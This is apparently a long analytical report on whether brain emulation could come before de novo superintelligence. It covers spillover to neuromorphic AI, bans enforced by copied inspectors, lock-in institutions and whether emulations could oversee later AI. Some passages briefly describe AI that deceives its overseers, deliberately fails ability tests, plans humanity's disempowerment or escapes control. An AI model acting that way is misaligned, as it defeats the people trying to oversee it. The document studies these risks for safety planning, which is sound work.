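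The group put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first, so it was not comparing emulation with a safe alternative. When a reader asked whether the argument about timing also counted against speeding up de novo AI, one participant in the discussion agreed that it did. The group's estimates were guesses by a small number of people, and the report itself describes many shortcomings in how the organisers collected them.

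Another reader doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first. This reader argued that a team with a working model of a neuron is about as far from neuromorphic AI as a team with a transistor is from ordinary AI, because the hard part is knowing how to put the pieces together. The reply was that evolution has already shaped neurons to produce intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to assemble them. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so researchers will probably be able to simulate those well before the whole brain.

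The reply is persuasive about partial emulation but less so about neuromorphic AI. A good model of the visual cortex, which would be a partial emulation, might recognise cracks in girders and still contribute very little to a general AI. The spillover would prevent an emulation civilization from ever forming only if it included whatever lets people solve new problems.

### Benson-Tilsen's case against emulation research

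In 2026 the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made the most developed argument that brain-derived AI would take the place of AI built from scratch. He accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, because it might enhance its own intelligence and then find a way to stop AI from killing everyone. He thinks the risks of creating such emulations would probably be worth taking. But he objects to the research that leads to them, because he considers it harmful to have solved between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation and expects most projects to stop in that range.

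The argument depends on some parts of the problem being harder than others. Some brain areas are easier to reach than others, some kinds of cell are rarer, and some changes take milliseconds while others take days. A project will therefore solve some parts years before the rest. Each solved part is a partial emulation in his broad sense, which includes even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. AI developers could combine it with methods they already have. They don't need Ana's memories, personality or conscience, so they can start using the results long before an emulation project can.

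Benson-Tilsen's impression is that AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience so far. He says this is because neuroscience has not yet found much worth taking. That may be right, but the brain's methods may instead be of little use to people who build machines, and the history so far doesn't show which explanation is better. His claim also applies only to a research project that came close to a true emulation, which he thinks would have made dangerous parts of the brain available well before it finished.

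### Filling gaps with machine learning

Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recordings of a living human brain at the level of single cells will probably never be possible. They propose instead to study small animals in which researchers can measure both structure and activity, train models that predict one from the other, and apply those models to larger brains.

Benson-Tilsen objects that every gap a team fills by training makes the result less human. Training finds a mechanism that works, which is much easier than finding the particular one that people have. Testing whether a system is useful is also easier than testing whether it is human. A team might end up with a mind that behaves like Ana for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because it learns from experience by rules that no human brain uses.

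Minnick and colleagues could correct their simulated fly's smell memory because they had data from living flies to match. Without those data, they could still have adjusted the connections until the simulated fly found food, but many different settings might have passed that test, and only some would have resembled a real fly's.

This seriously affects the sequencing argument, because people would trust Ana's emulation on the grounds that it works the way she does. The size of the effect depends on what the training fills in. Ana might change very little if training only estimates how strongly a synapse responds, and the estimate is checked against thousands of measurements. But if training replaces her long-term learning, it could change what she comes to care about over several years, and nobody would have a record of how she should have developed to check it against.

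### Could a project avoid the spillover?

It might be possible to copy a brain without understanding it. With a scanner that recorded every atom in a person's head, and a computer able to simulate them all, someone could run that person without learning how they think. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is coherent but sees no practical version of it. Real projects have to work out what they can leave out, and that requires models of how the parts work. Even without that understanding, a team able to copy a whole brain could use the same tools to copy a piece of cortex.

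A single large project could also keep its partial results secret until it had a complete emulation. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is implausible for a scientific effort that would take many people many years, because staff change jobs and outsiders learn just from knowing that something is possible.

A project could also leave out the rules by which synapses change over minutes and days. This would keep the most valuable part of the brain's design from spreading, but the resulting person could not form new memories or ideas. Benson-Tilsen compares the usefulness of a one-minute human to that of language models, which already exist.

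One commenter thought all of this mostly didn't matter, because AI companies are making rapid progress without any help from brain research. On this view, either governments ban AI research and the leak does no harm, or they don't and the companies build superintelligence anyway. Benson-Tilsen replied that a ban would be weakest against ideas that need little computing power, and that emulation research would keep producing such ideas under another name. Benson-Tilsen also argued that the hope behind emulation is that an uploaded person could do something existing AI cannot, such as quickly making themselves more intelligent. If so, that ability will exist inside a computer some time before the project succeeds, and others can take it.

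The second answer is hard for a defender of emulation to rebut. Either an emulation has no abilities that AI lacks, which leaves less reason to want one, or it has some, which gives AI developers a reason to steal them. A defender could still reply that Ana is valuable for her trustworthiness, which AI developers have no use for, or that her abilities depend on the whole brain and can't be stolen in parts.

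The other figure that matters is how dangerous neuromorphic AI would be compared with de novo AI. Let *n* be the chance that a project aimed at emulation produces neuromorphic AI first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 25% if neuromorphic AI comes first, 20% if de novo AI comes first, and 10% for the whole route through emulation, including any second transition. Working towards emulation is then safer than leaving it alone if

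0.25 × *n* + 0.10 × (1 − *n*) < 0.20,

which holds when *n* is below two thirds. If neuromorphic AI were no more dangerous than de novo AI, spillover could waste the effort but would not by itself make matters worse than the direct route, unless it also brought superintelligence forward.

The case for a large difference between brain-derived and de novo AI has weakened since Bostrom made it in 2014. A system assembled from brain parts would be hard to understand, but people could still hope then that the makers of de novo AI would know what each part of it did. That hope has faded now that the leading AI systems are trained neural networks.

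### The dispute over mapping the brain's wiring

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen that a project to create true human emulations would produce dangerous abilities first. But he defends the narrower goal of completely mapping a brain's wiring, or connectome. In an exchange of comments with Benson-Tilsen, he argued that such a map would contribute little to AI and quite a lot to understanding human drives.

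His case rests on how much researchers already know about each part of the brain. Tens of thousands of papers have studied the mouse cortex, and a project called MICrONS has produced detailed data on its wiring. A map of the whole brain is unlikely to reveal anything about a small piece of cortex that a cheaper study has not already measured. The map might in principle show what an animal knows, but AI systems are already good at applying existing knowledge. The dangerous knowledge is how a brain works out something new, and a map doesn't show learning as it happens because it captures the wiring at a single moment.

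The drives are different because researchers have studied so few of the neuron groups involved. Byrnes wants a map to help researchers choose which groups to study individually, since that work is slow. He does not expect it to identify the cells responsible for compassion. He thinks a bare human map might be possible by about 2040, or after 2050 if money is short or the technology proves difficult.

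Byrnes also distinguishes between what a mind is trying to achieve and how it achieves it. AI developers need to know how a mind achieves its goals to build a powerful system, so somebody will discover that sooner or later. Hardly anyone needs to know what a mind is trying to achieve to build such a system, so people who want that knowledge before superintelligence arrives have to pursue it deliberately.

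Benson-Tilsen replied that his argument was not mainly about wiring maps. He doubts that mapping alone would produce an emulation, though he thinks it might help. But a map of the whole brain would include the cortex, and he thinks publishing one would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. He is also wary of anyone who offers a large gain in safety for a small acceleration of AI. People have made that offer before with bad results, and their funders could not tell the good projects from the bad, which he compared to shopping at a used-car lot where there is probably a bargain but the buyer can't identify it.

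Byrnes called this an overreaction, because people should still judge each proposal on its merits despite past failures. Benson-Tilsen also doubted that research could explain what values are while staying safe by avoiding the core of how intelligence works.

The underlying disagreement was about timing. Benson-Tilsen wants to delay general AI for as long as possible and thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away. In an illustration with made-up numbers, he would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of making AI safe. Byrnes expects that people will eventually have to make superintelligence safe, and he wants to start now on research that will take decades. They left the question unresolved.

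Byrnes has the stronger argument about what a wiring map reveals, since it does not include the brain's learning rules. But other research would probably use the map too. Anyone trying to work out the cortex's learning rules could test their ideas against it, and they could ignore the hypothalamus.

### Flourish and the search for the "core algorithm"

At least one company, Flourish, is developing AI based on the brain. The former Amazon executive Rob Williams and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded it in 2025. It plans to collect data at several scales, which one of its neuroscientists has described as a way to discover the brain's "core algorithm". In June 2026 Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, and Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

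The company plans to open its own neuroscience laboratory, equip it with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small structures in the cortex that may play a key role in processing information. An emulation project would also want these tools and this research. By Schons's estimates, the same money is about five times the cost of a first convincing emulation of a fruit fly, or half the cost of one of a mouse.

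Flourish's commercial aim is AI that uses less electricity, which explains why it is not trying to copy a person. Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported this aim in April, before the deal closed. By the company's figures, one server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. If Ana's emulation needs 20,000 such cards, the earlier central estimate, it would use about 600,000 times as much energy as Ana's living brain. A customer who wants cheaper computing therefore has reason to pay for the brain's methods but not for a whole emulated brain.

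The funding is good evidence that the incentive Benson-Tilsen describes exists. Investors will pay hundreds of millions of dollars for partial knowledge of the brain, without waiting for anyone to emulate a whole one. But the funding is not evidence that the search will succeed. The main things SiliconANGLE reported about the company in June were plans: a breakthrough within five years, a more than tenfold cut in energy use, and, sooner, a model for consumer devices that can learn continuously. Neither the funding nor these plans show that the cortex has a single core algorithm, or that such an algorithm would beat the methods AI developers already use.

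Continuous learning is the most relevant of these goals, because most brain models leave out long-term learning. A company that found the brain's rules for it would have solved one of the hardest problems in emulation and put the solution straight into a commercial product with no human drives. Benson-Tilsen allows that this could change his advice. If a company such as Flourish had already discovered the dangerous algorithms but not yet built a dangerous AI with them, an emulation project would have little left to leak, and a race to complete a human emulation might make sense.

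### Taking brains apart after emulation succeeds

Suppose none of this happens in time, and an emulation civilization forms. Its researchers would be able to study brains in ways that are impossible today. Every signal in Ana's emulation is a number in a computer's memory, so they could record all of them at once. They could save her state, run her through the same minute twice, and silence one small region the second time. They could watch a synapse change from month to month without destroying any tissue.

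Complete access does not guarantee understanding, as developers of neural networks know. But the researchers could make a lot of progress by trial and error. They could cut out a region of an emulated brain, give it suitable inputs, and see whether it still worked.

An emulation civilization would have a strong reason to try running only the parts of a brain that a job needs. Suppose the part of Ana's brain that recognises a cracked girder contains 1% of her synapses, and that hardware needs rise in proportion to the number of synapses. At the earlier central estimate, that part would need 200 chips and cost $400 an hour, compared with $40,000 for all of Ana. An employer who only wanted girders inspected would save 99% of the cost if the part worked on its own.

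*Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias, compares the human mind to an established software framework, a set of shared designs that other programs depend on. An engineer at Microsoft in 1990 who wanted to influence the software of 2016 should have hoped that Microsoft would stay dominant, because later software would then have had to fit in with its designs. If rivals had replaced Microsoft quickly, they would have rebuilt most things from scratch.

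Hanson thinks the same applies to minds. If ordinary software displaces people directly, its designers will borrow what they can from the brain, but they won't understand much of it. By the time they do, they may have invested so much in other methods that brain designs are no longer worth adopting. If emulations come first, they will do most of the work for a long time, so new systems for trade, communication and government will have to suit human minds. Emulations will also learn to separate useful parts of their own brains, and these parts will fit easily into an economy already built around such minds.

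Hanson expects a gradual change. Most modifications to emulated brains would be small, because employers would want workers who were more productive in existing jobs. Minds, jobs and social relations would change together, and conventional software would include more brain-like parts as people learned to make them. He thinks replacing humans directly with software would be more jarring and would preserve less of today's world.

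### How much the later software would inherit

A reader of Hanson's post asked what lasting influence horses had on transport, as a stage between walking and cars. One reply was that horses' needs were so close to people's that society had changed little to accommodate them. The question points to a weakness in the prediction, because an intermediate stage leaves a large legacy only if its parts are useful in what follows. Horses dominated land transport for a very long time, but their parts were not used to build cars.

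Brain parts may not be useful if the brain is as tightly integrated as Hanson thinks. A region removed from Ana might work badly without the rest of her, and designers might find it easier to train a new network for the job. Hanson reasonably expects the ability to separate parts to improve along with the ability to modify brains, but this means the parts would become available late. In the meantime, emulated AI researchers would be improving ordinary software. The two kinds of work would probably merge, with some systems using brain parts, some using ordinary software, and many using both.

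Whether the change is "gradual" also depends on how time is measured. Hanson measures how long human influence would last mainly by how many times the economy doubles and how far technology changes. If the emulation era lasts ten months, as in his earlier estimate, the change might seem gradual to a fast emulation but abrupt to a living person.

Even a gradual and thorough inheritance might not include human values. Hanson expects later software to take computational features, design elements and standards from minds. A system could recognise objects, plan and use language by methods taken directly from Ana's brain, and still pursue whatever goal its owner gave it. Under Byrnes's division, this is the likely result of keeping only the profitable parts. Ana's employer makes money from her ability to plan a bridge but not from her loneliness, which comes from the same subsystem as much of her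 concern for other people.

The change could then lead to a superintelligence that no one had built from scratch, with no single step at which human motives obviously disappeared. An emulation civilization would avoid this for as long as it kept whole minds in charge and used brain parts only as tools. But it would give up the savings that made the parts attractive, and any firm that put the parts in charge would have lower costs than a firm that kept paying for Ana.

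## Could an emulation civilization ban de novo superintelligence for good?

Firms, governments and ambitious clans might all want superintelligence, but an emulation civilization could forbid them from building it. If the ban held forever, nobody would build a superintelligence from scratch.

Governments can delay a technology by law, but stopping it for good is much harder. A ban on de novo superintelligence has to work every year, and it fails for everyone if a single laboratory builds one.

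### The arithmetic of a permanent ban

Let *h*₁ be the chance that the ban fails in its first year, *h*₂ the chance that it fails in its second year if it has lasted that long, and so on. The chance that it survives *n* years is

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

If the yearly chance of failure never changes, this product shrinks towards zero, however small the chance is. The ban has a positive probability of lasting for ever only if the yearly chances fall towards zero fast enough that their sum over the whole future is finite. The table compares four imaginary bans that all start with a 1% yearly chance of failure.

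| How the yearly chance changes | Total of all yearly chances | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1 million years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | Infinite | 37% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | Infinite | 95% | 87% | 0 |
| Falls by a hundredth of itself each year | 100% | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Halves every year | 2% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Suppose a ban's chance of failing each year is 1% divided by the number of the year, so 1% in year 1 and 0.5% in year 2. The ban is certain to fail eventually, but its cumulative chance of failure would take about 10³⁰ years to reach one half, so it is permanent for any practical purpose. To last that long, a ban needs a yearly chance of failure that starts low and keeps falling.

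The yearly chance that the ban fails might decrease if the authorities learn from each attempt to break it, or if the people who want to break it lose influence. It could also increase as chips get cheaper and published ideas about learning make an illegal project easier. A project that needs a government's resources today might need only a firm's resources later, so enforcement would have to improve just to keep the chance from increasing.

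### Subjective years or calendar years?

The faster emulations run, the more subjective years they experience in each calendar year. Suppose a ban has a 0.1% chance of failing in each subjective year. At 1,000 times human speed, it has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving one calendar year. At five times human speed, the ceiling in the earlier hardware estimate, that chance is 99.5%. The chance that the ban is still in force after ten calendar years is about one in 22,000 at the faster speed and 95% at the slower one.

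Anything that consists mainly of thinking, such as inventing an algorithm, planning a conspiracy or growing tired of an old law, should be measured in subjective time, but calendar time is the right measure for things that emulations can't speed up. Training a large neural network on a given set of chips, for example, takes just as long however fast the engineers think. If every illegal project needed a year on a large computer, a fast society could make no more attempts per calendar year than a slow one with the same computers. The ban's 0.1% chance of failing might then apply to each calendar year.

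Most ways of breaking a ban probably involve both thinking and waiting. A larger population of emulations would contain more potential lawbreakers, but also more potential inspectors. The inspectors would have to run about as fast as the researchers they watched. At 1,000 times human speed, researchers could do eleven months of work while a biological human inspector slept for eight hours.

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan made a similar calculation about a different danger, that emulations would expropriate humanity, in an exchange with Hanson on Econlib. Hanson had called it "a reasonable hope" that emulations would leave living people's property alone, because both groups might depend on the same laws and markets. Caplan replied that emulations experience millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he put the chance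 per human year at around 40%. That figure implies about 100 generations per human year. At Hanson's typical speed, and with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 generations and the chance would be 18%.

Hanson answered that he had offered a hope and not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two his scenario covers. He did not dispute the arithmetic. Caplan then asked whether his argument was wrong, and if so, why.

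One possible answer is that the generations are not independent. If shared laws restrain one generation, they probably restrain the next, so a long peace is evidence that the arrangement is sound. The same reasoning applies to a ban. Suppose a ban is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.001% chance of failure per subjective year, or weak, with a 1% chance. The average is about 0.5%, and a ban with a constant 0.5% chance of failure would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 subjective years. The uncertain ban has a chance of about 50%, because it will almost certainly survive if it is strong. Caplan's method can therefore be too pessimistic when people are unsure how strong an arrangement is.

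Caplan also doubted Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every month. He argued that attempts to grow an economy faster run into more bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources. This is consistent with his expropriation argument, which took Hanson's scenario as given. If physical and political bottlenecks also slowed illegal AI projects, calendar time would matter more, and a ban would be safer than it appears from the calculation at 1,000 times human speed.

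In another respect, a ban is harder to keep than a promise not to take humans' property, because taking it would require a great many emulations to cooperate, while one well-equipped group might be able to build a superintelligence.

### A police force of copies

Shulman has proposed a way to keep enforcement reliable for a very long time. Suppose a government wants inspectors who will never take a bribe from an AI laboratory. It saves a copy of Ana while she firmly believes in the ban. It then puts copies of her through psychological tests and staged temptations, and examines the software that runs them. Every copy starts with the same motives, so the results apply to all the inspectors the government later creates from the saved copy.

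Ana's loyalty might weaken over the years, so each inspector works only briefly before the government deletes her and starts a fresh copy from the saved file. This requires inspectors who accept deletion. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times, if other copies would carry on her life's projects. Other people might see deletion as no worse than waking up with no memory of the previous evening. In a 2009 survey that he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies.

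A government could make one such inspector for each of its other residents. If all the emulations ran at the same speed, the inspectors would take up half the hardware used for emulations, which gives a rough idea of how much hardware very thorough enforcement might need.

Shulman extends the method to treaties between states that don't trust each other. Each state contributes copies of its own loyal emulation to joint inspection teams, which test every citizen of both states for violations. The procedure has several safeguards:

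- The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and all of them can examine what the program sees and hears.
- Any member can raise the alarm with the outside world without the others' permission.
- Messages to the outside are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them.
- The states regularly return the team to its saved state, so that it forgets any military secrets it has learned.

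The last safeguard removes a common reason for refusing inspections. A country could let foreign inspectors into its most secret laboratories, because the inspectors would forget everything except what they had reported openly.

Resetting inspectors works well to keep them from losing belief in the rule, but it helps less when the world around them changes. An inspector restored from a file that is 500 subjective years old knows nothing about the methods people have since invented for hiding a training run. Someone has to teach her, and whoever chooses the lessons can influence what she looks for. If inspectors can pass on only short public messages, they will also have trouble explaining what they learned about evasion, and lawbreakers can read the same messages.

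### The same powers in the wrong hands

The inspectors' loyalty would be just as useful to a tyrant. Shulman writes that an army, civil service and police force of identical copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He concludes that superorganisms make it easier for a single world power to form, which reduces the danger of unrestrained competition but increases the danger of a world power with bad values.

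Shulman also expects competition to favour superorganisms whether or not anyone wants them to enforce a ban. When wages are close to the cost of hardware, a lineage that accepts deletion can outbid one that doesn't, and emulations who care about their own survival can no longer afford to run. National laws might protect them, but even small handicaps compound quickly when an economy doubles every few weeks. If two countries' economies start equal, and one doubles every four weeks while its less regulated rival doubles every three, the rival's economy is about 20 times as large after a year.

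War adds to the pressure. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. The threat of such losses deters ordinary people, but a superorganism could treat them as routine deletion and make new copies on captured hardware. Superorganisms that had agreed to ban superintelligence would therefore have less reason to fear a war over the treaty than human countries would.

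The result could be a civilization that enforces its ban perfectly but no longer cares about most of what people value. Shulman thinks this might happen even before the superorganisms unite. He recommends choosing, testing and raising the first emulations carefully, so that whatever takes power later descends from good people.

### Hanson's doubts about superorganisms

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agrees that creatures with the same values cooperate more easily, but he doubts that the effect is large. In nature and in human history, loyalty is often strong within a body, a team or a firm but much weaker across a species or a nation. People who want exactly the same thing can also still coordinate badly.

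He thinks shared values would be hard to maintain because a mind's values may be mixed up with everything else it has learned. He reads Shulman's argument as treating values as a small file that someone could easily copy into any number of minds. If one copy of Ana spends years designing bridges and another spends them running a bank, both their skills and their values will adapt to the work, and there may be no simple way to combine what they have learned. A government could restart everyone from a single file, but its workers would then be average at everything. Humans are already well adapted to loyal teams, so he expects any further gain in loyalty to reduce something else, such as mental agility.

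Hanson also argues that property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of the benefits Shulman wants. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. A society of emulations would need courts anyway to prevent theft between unrelated emulations, and extending the same law to copies of one person would take little extra effort. He concludes that emulation might, at most, lead to somewhat larger organisations than today's.

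These objections are stronger against Shulman's prediction that superorganisms would take over the economy than against his design for a police force. A government can pay inspectors out of taxes even if they are less productive than other workers. Contracts can't replace inspectors, because a laboratory and its investors can agree to a contract that suits them both and endangers everyone else, and somebody has to stop them.

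Hanson's point about scale is harder to answer, because a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere. If shared values rarely hold large groups together, a worldwide ban would depend on treaties between many different lineages, each with its own idea of how strict to be. His point about specialists also applies to inspection, because an inspector who is average at everything would have to catch the world's best AI researchers.

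### Institutions that could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that digital minds could make institutions far more durable than any in history. They claim that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, the world's major powers could set up an institution that pursued a chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of their example goals is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

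Human institutions change partly because their founders die and later generations read the founding documents differently. A digital institution could keep the founders themselves, or minds that judge as they did. Error-correcting codes would protect the files storing these minds from damage, and copies in many places would protect them from local disasters. When a new situation arose, the institution could start several copies of a founder, explain the facts to each in a different way, and have them discuss what to do. It could often reset the minds doing routine work, and have newer minds supervise any whose jobs required years of experience.

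Voting would deal with random drift. If each judge has a 10% chance of having drifted far enough to decide a case wrongly, and the errors are independent, a majority of 11 judges is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But eleven copies of Ana with the same education would tend to make the same mistakes, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest using judges with slightly different backgrounds.

An institution with unchallenged military and economic power could also watch for outside threats. It would have to stop others from building highly destructive weapons or a rival institution, and from leaving for parts of space beyond its control. Such an institution is the most plausible way for a ban's yearly chance of failure to keep falling, because every potential rival would become weaker relative to it.

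The argument is about what would be technically possible. Its authors don't claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution, and they think it only "more likely than not" that one could practically eliminate drift from within. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, considers the idea that societies could stay stable for billions of years a weak part of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy".

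An emulation civilization would also lack some of what the argument relies on. At the earlier central estimate of $40,000 an hour, emulations cost far more than people. Part of the case for durability is that developers could design an AI to pursue a single goal, whereas people nearly always care about other things too, such as survival and status. An emulated inspector would share those desires. The civilization could instead inspect with purpose-built AI of human ability, but then it would have to allow the kind of research that leads towards superintelligence.

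### What would the ban forbid?

A law against superhuman AI built from scratch would leave emulations free to enhance themselves. It might also fail to cover neuromorphic AI, since a developer could argue that parts of it came from a brain. A superintelligence produced by either route could then repeal or ignore the law. So even a perfectly enforced ban on de novo AI would last only as long as the limits on these other routes.

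Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and direct the United States to seek worldwide agreements against it, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

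The bill's definition of superintelligence changed within weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Both versions also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

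If a court decided that an emulation was an AI system, Ana would be illegal under the first definition from the moment she woke up, because a faithful copy of a person matches a person. Under the later definition, she would be legal until someone enhanced her enough.

The bill also outlaws any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six such characteristics, starting with the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include a system's capacity to deceive humans and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Ana can deceive humans, as anyone can, so this provision would make her illegal even if the main definition did not. An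 emulated AI researcher would also be illegal under the provision on automating research, because their ordinary work would count as automated AI research.

| What the law forbids | Faithful emulation | Enhanced emulation | Superhuman neuromorphic AI | Superhuman de novo AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI built from scratch | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed | Banned |
| Any system that beats people at most tasks | Allowed | Banned once it does so | Banned | Banned |
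| Any system that matches people | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Any system with a precursor trait | Banned, because people can lie | Banned | Banned | Banned |

An emulation civilization would want a rule similar to the one against systems that beat people at most tasks. It would then have to decide whether a million copies of Ana, each with ordinary human ability, count as one system. It would also need tests of ability that a clever emulation couldn't deliberately fail.

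Limits on computing power would be easier to check, but they fit emulations poorly. The bill would pause work on AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, as Stan reports. Nobody trains Ana in that sense, because her developers copy what she already knows. But a brain learns whenever it runs. The streamlined emulation in the earlier estimate uses 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. If all of Ana's thinking counted as training, she would reach the limit after four to thirteen months at human speed.

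A wide ban leaves fewer gaps, but more people have something to gain from repealing it. The critics' objection to the bill illustrates this problem. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI systems already in use because of what later systems might do, and points out that its sponsors describe current models as able to automate research.

### A ban before the first emulation

Most of this discussion assumes that emulations would write the ban. Since AI is so far ahead of brain emulation, living people would probably have to write it first.

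The 2026 memo behind the earlier hardware estimates reaches the same conclusion, because emulations could not otherwise compete with AI. Its best case for emulation is a world that has recognised the danger, stopped AI development everywhere, and kept it stopped long enough to build and use emulations.

The author then asks how much it would help to build them sooner. Let *h* be the monthly chance that the moratorium collapses, *T* the number of months needed to build an emulation, and *Δ* the number of months that early investment saves. Saving time makes a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed during exactly those months. The chance of that is roughly

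*h* × *Δ* × e^(−*hT*).

The memo sets *T* at 12 months, assuming that general AI already exists and can help with the work, and estimates that spending $100 million beforehand would save about 0.3 months. If the moratorium's monthly chance of collapse, *h*, is 1%, the formula gives 0.27%. Speed matters little when the moratorium is very stable, because the emulations will arrive in time anyway. If *h* is 50%, the result is 0.04%, because the moratorium will almost certainly collapse before the emulations are ready. The result peaks at only about 0.9%, when *h* is one in twelve.

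The author thinks 0.3% is more reasonable, and gives a 1% chance to a world where emulations are useful and a moratorium is politically possible. If emulations arriving in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points in that world, spending $100 million lowers the overall risk by about three in a million. These inputs are guesses, but the formula shows that the strength of the moratorium matters far more than a few weeks' progress on emulation.

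If the moratorium begins before general AI exists, it has to last much longer. By Schons's central estimate, the first human emulation is more than 20 years away. A moratorium has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years if its risk of collapse is 5% each year, and an 82% chance if the risk is 1%.

An emulation civilization that came about in this way would inherit a working ban, with inspectors, rules for tracking chips and decades of experience. But the ban would be most likely to fail once the emulations arrived. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing per subjective year, it would have a 97.5% chance of lasting through 25 years at human speed. It would then have only a 37% chance of lasting through the 1,000 subjective years in the first calendar year at 1,000 times that speed.

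The ban could last longer if it also limited how fast emulations may run. If failures depend on subjective time, slowing emulations from 1,000 times human speed to five times would protect the ban as much as making enforcement 200 times more reliable. But the limit would slow all their other work too, so a country that ignored it would gain a large advantage.

### What permanence would cost

With a permanent ban, the civilization would give up whatever a safe superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases that emulated doctors can't cure or preventing a catastrophe. This loss would grow with time. A ban that is sensible while nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe would be a terrible mistake if researchers found out how and the law never changed.

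The strongest protections against drift would make that mistake harder to correct. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a cautious institution might refuse to let its members think about questions that could change their values. In the extreme case, it would halt progress in philosophy and perhaps in technology. Judges restored from old files would also tend to reject new evidence that superintelligence had become safe, because the institution exists to detect and reverse changes of opinion.

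Enforcing the ban would also concentrate power. Inspectors who can enter every laboratory and question every citizen could also use those powers to find dissidents. Whoever controlled the inspectors when the ban became permanent might keep that control for as long as the ban lasted, even if they had supported it mainly to gain that control.

Regular reviews would let a society correct its mistakes, but each review could also produce a bad decision. Suppose emulations reconsider the ban every 25 subjective years, with a 1% chance each time of wrongly lifting it. At 1,000 times human speed, they would hold 40 reviews in a calendar year, and the ban would have a 67% chance of surviving all of them. Requiring agreement from several independent groups would reduce this risk but also make it harder to lift the ban when that was the right decision.

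A temporary ban meant to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe would avoid many of these drawbacks. If they need 200 subjective years and the ban has a 0.1% chance of failing in each one, it has an 82% chance of lasting long enough. That chance is the same whether the work takes 40 calendar years at five times human speed or 73 days at 1,000 times, because the research and the attempts to break the ban speed up together. This holds only if the research is mostly thinking. If it also requires experiments that take ten calendar years, emulations at 1,000 times human speed would live through 10,000 subjective years before the results came in, and the ban would almost certainly have failed by then.

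## Do these routes improve the case for emulation first, or move its risks?

An emulation civilization might build de novo AI, enhance its own members, make new machines out of brain parts or enforce a ban. Each has its own dangers, which have to be weighed against the danger of living people building superintelligence directly.

### Why a second transition might be easier to survive

Bostrom points out that mature AI would make emulations obsolete for everything except preserving individual people, but emulations would never make AI obsolete. He still gives several reasons to expect AI to be less dangerous when it arrives in an emulation civilization.

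One argument for emulation first is that the arrival of superhuman AI would then change less. If biological humans built the first superhuman AI, it might also be the first mind able to copy itself and run at a computer's speed. In an emulation civilization, minds with those abilities would already be doing most of the work.

The people in charge of the AI would also be closer to it in ability. If Ana ran as fast as the AI, she could check its work as it went along. Salamon added that faster chips would speed up both the AI and the emulations watching it. Bostrom gives this argument little weight because the AI could still be far more intelligent than any emulation, so Ana might have time to read everything it wrote and still not see what it was planning.

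Emulations who were smarter than ordinary people, not just faster, would have a better chance of controlling an AI. A project could get some of this benefit by scanning very able people. To get more, it would have to enhance the emulations, which would risk value drift in the people it was relying on for safety.

Finally, emulation could lengthen its first developer's lead in subjective time. Bostrom imagines a project six months ahead of its nearest rival, whose emulations are cooperative, patient and concerned about safety. At 100,000 times human speed, they could work on controlling AI for 50,000 subjective years before the rival had any emulations. Salamon notes that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb, and that at 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead becomes 4,000 subjective years.

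### How much a lead would buy

Speed matters a great deal to this argument. The table adds the ceiling of five times human speed from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

| Calendar lead | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 100,000 times |
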